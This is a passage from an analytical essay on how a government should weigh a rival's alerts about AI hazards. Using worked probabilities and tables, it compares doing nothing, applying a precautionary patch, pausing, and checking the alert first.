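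- doing nothing: 100p
- the precaution: 2 + 50p
- the full pause: 30

The recipient should take the precaution when p is between 4% and 56%, and pause when p is above 56%. Without the precaution, the recipient should pause when p is above 30%. Having a less burdensome option than pausing therefore lowers the value of p at which the recipient should act, but raises the value at which it should pause.

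The next table uses the earlier figures, in which a hazard arises in 2% of months and the reporter sends an alert in 90% of those.

| False-alert rate | Posterior | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from the precaution | Loss from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 64.7 | 34.4 | 30 |
| 5% | 27% | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30 |
| 20% | 8% | 8.4 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 50% | 4% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 30 |

The pause is worthwhile only if the reporter's false-alert rate is below about 1.4%, while the precautionary patch is worthwhile at rates up to about 44%. Hardly any rival will have a record good enough to justify a pause on its word alone, but alerts from most rivals could justify a patch even if those rivals were unreliable.

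A reporter can lower these thresholds by exaggerating the hazard. If it claims a harm of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for a pause falls from 56% to 5.6%, and a reporter with a false-alert rate as high as 31% could obtain a pause. Such claims are sometimes plausible. Al-Sayed warns, for example, that an AI agent could get into networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. But the recipient should estimate the harm from its own knowledge of its systems, and treat an extreme figure as a claim that needs evidence.

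### What the reporter asks for

An honest reporter that wants a quick reaction should ask for the least demanding step that would help. A recipient with serious doubts can still agree to a patch, which removes half the harm while the two sides argue about the rest. If the reporter asks only for a pause, the recipient may do nothing.

The request is also evidence about the reporter's motives. One rival's alerts might always ask for a pause, while another's ask only for a patch. Suppose the first has much to gain from lying and sends false alerts in 5% of months, while the second has little to gain and does so in 0.5%. An alert from the first raises the probability of a hazard to 27%, which justifies only the precaution. An alert from the second raises it to 79%, which would justify a pause even though the alert asked only for a patch. The difference would shrink once liars noticed it, because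 they would start asking for patches in the hope that the recipient would pause anyway.

For this reason, penalties would work better if they increased with how much the sender asked the other side to do. Either government could send an alert that included no request, or only a request for a patch, with no penalty for honest error, much as pilots report to NASA. A government that requested a pause would have to pause as well or put down a deposit. Governments could then still report incidents they were unsure about, and a lying government would face the largest penalties for the alerts that could do the most damage.

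Fifteen needless minor precautions burden the recipient as much as one needless pause, so a rival could wear the recipient down by repeatedly asking it to apply patches. The recipient also has to check that each patch is safe, since a hostile reporter could hide a back door in it.

### When to check first

A recipient can take the precaution at once and then check the alert before deciding whether to pause. Assume the check costs almost nothing and always reveals whether the alert is true, and that a pause prevents all the harm if it starts before the hazard strikes. If the posterior is between 4% and 56%, checking is always better than relying on the precaution alone, because the recipient would not have paused yet anyway.

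When p is above 56%, waiting can be worse than pausing immediately. Let h be the chance that a real hazard strikes before the check is finished. The expected loss from waiting is 2 + p × (50h + 30(1 − h)), compared with 30 for an immediate pause, so waiting is better if h is below (28 − 30p) ÷ (20p).

| Posterior | Check first if h is below | Longest worthwhile check, if a real hazard has a 10% chance of striking each day |
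|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 10 days |
| 80% | 25% | 2.7 days |
| 90% | 5.6% | 13 hours |
| 94% or more | Never | None |

Searching well-kept logs takes only hours, so it is almost always worth doing first. Waiting for inspectors, who may need days to arrive, makes sense only if the recipient is still quite doubtful or the hazard is slow. The table also assumes that the check is infallible. A recipient that would be nearly as worried after a clean result has little reason to wait for one.

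Some pauses can begin immediately and end early. If a full pause would last thirty days, at a loss of 1 a day, the recipient can stop for three days while it checks the alert, then resume if the alert proves false. With a 10% daily chance that a real hazard strikes, this is better than either the precaution or a three-day check without a pause whenever the posterior probability that the alert is true is above about 12%. This approach suits a training run, which engineers can stop and restart from a saved copy, but not a power grid, where disconnecting the control systems may do most of its damage in the first hour.

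Even a short halt benefits a reporter that wants to cause delay. Ten false alerts that each stopped work for three days would delay the recipient as much as one full pause. After the first few false alerts, the recipient should go back to checking new ones with only the precaution in place, instead of halting work.
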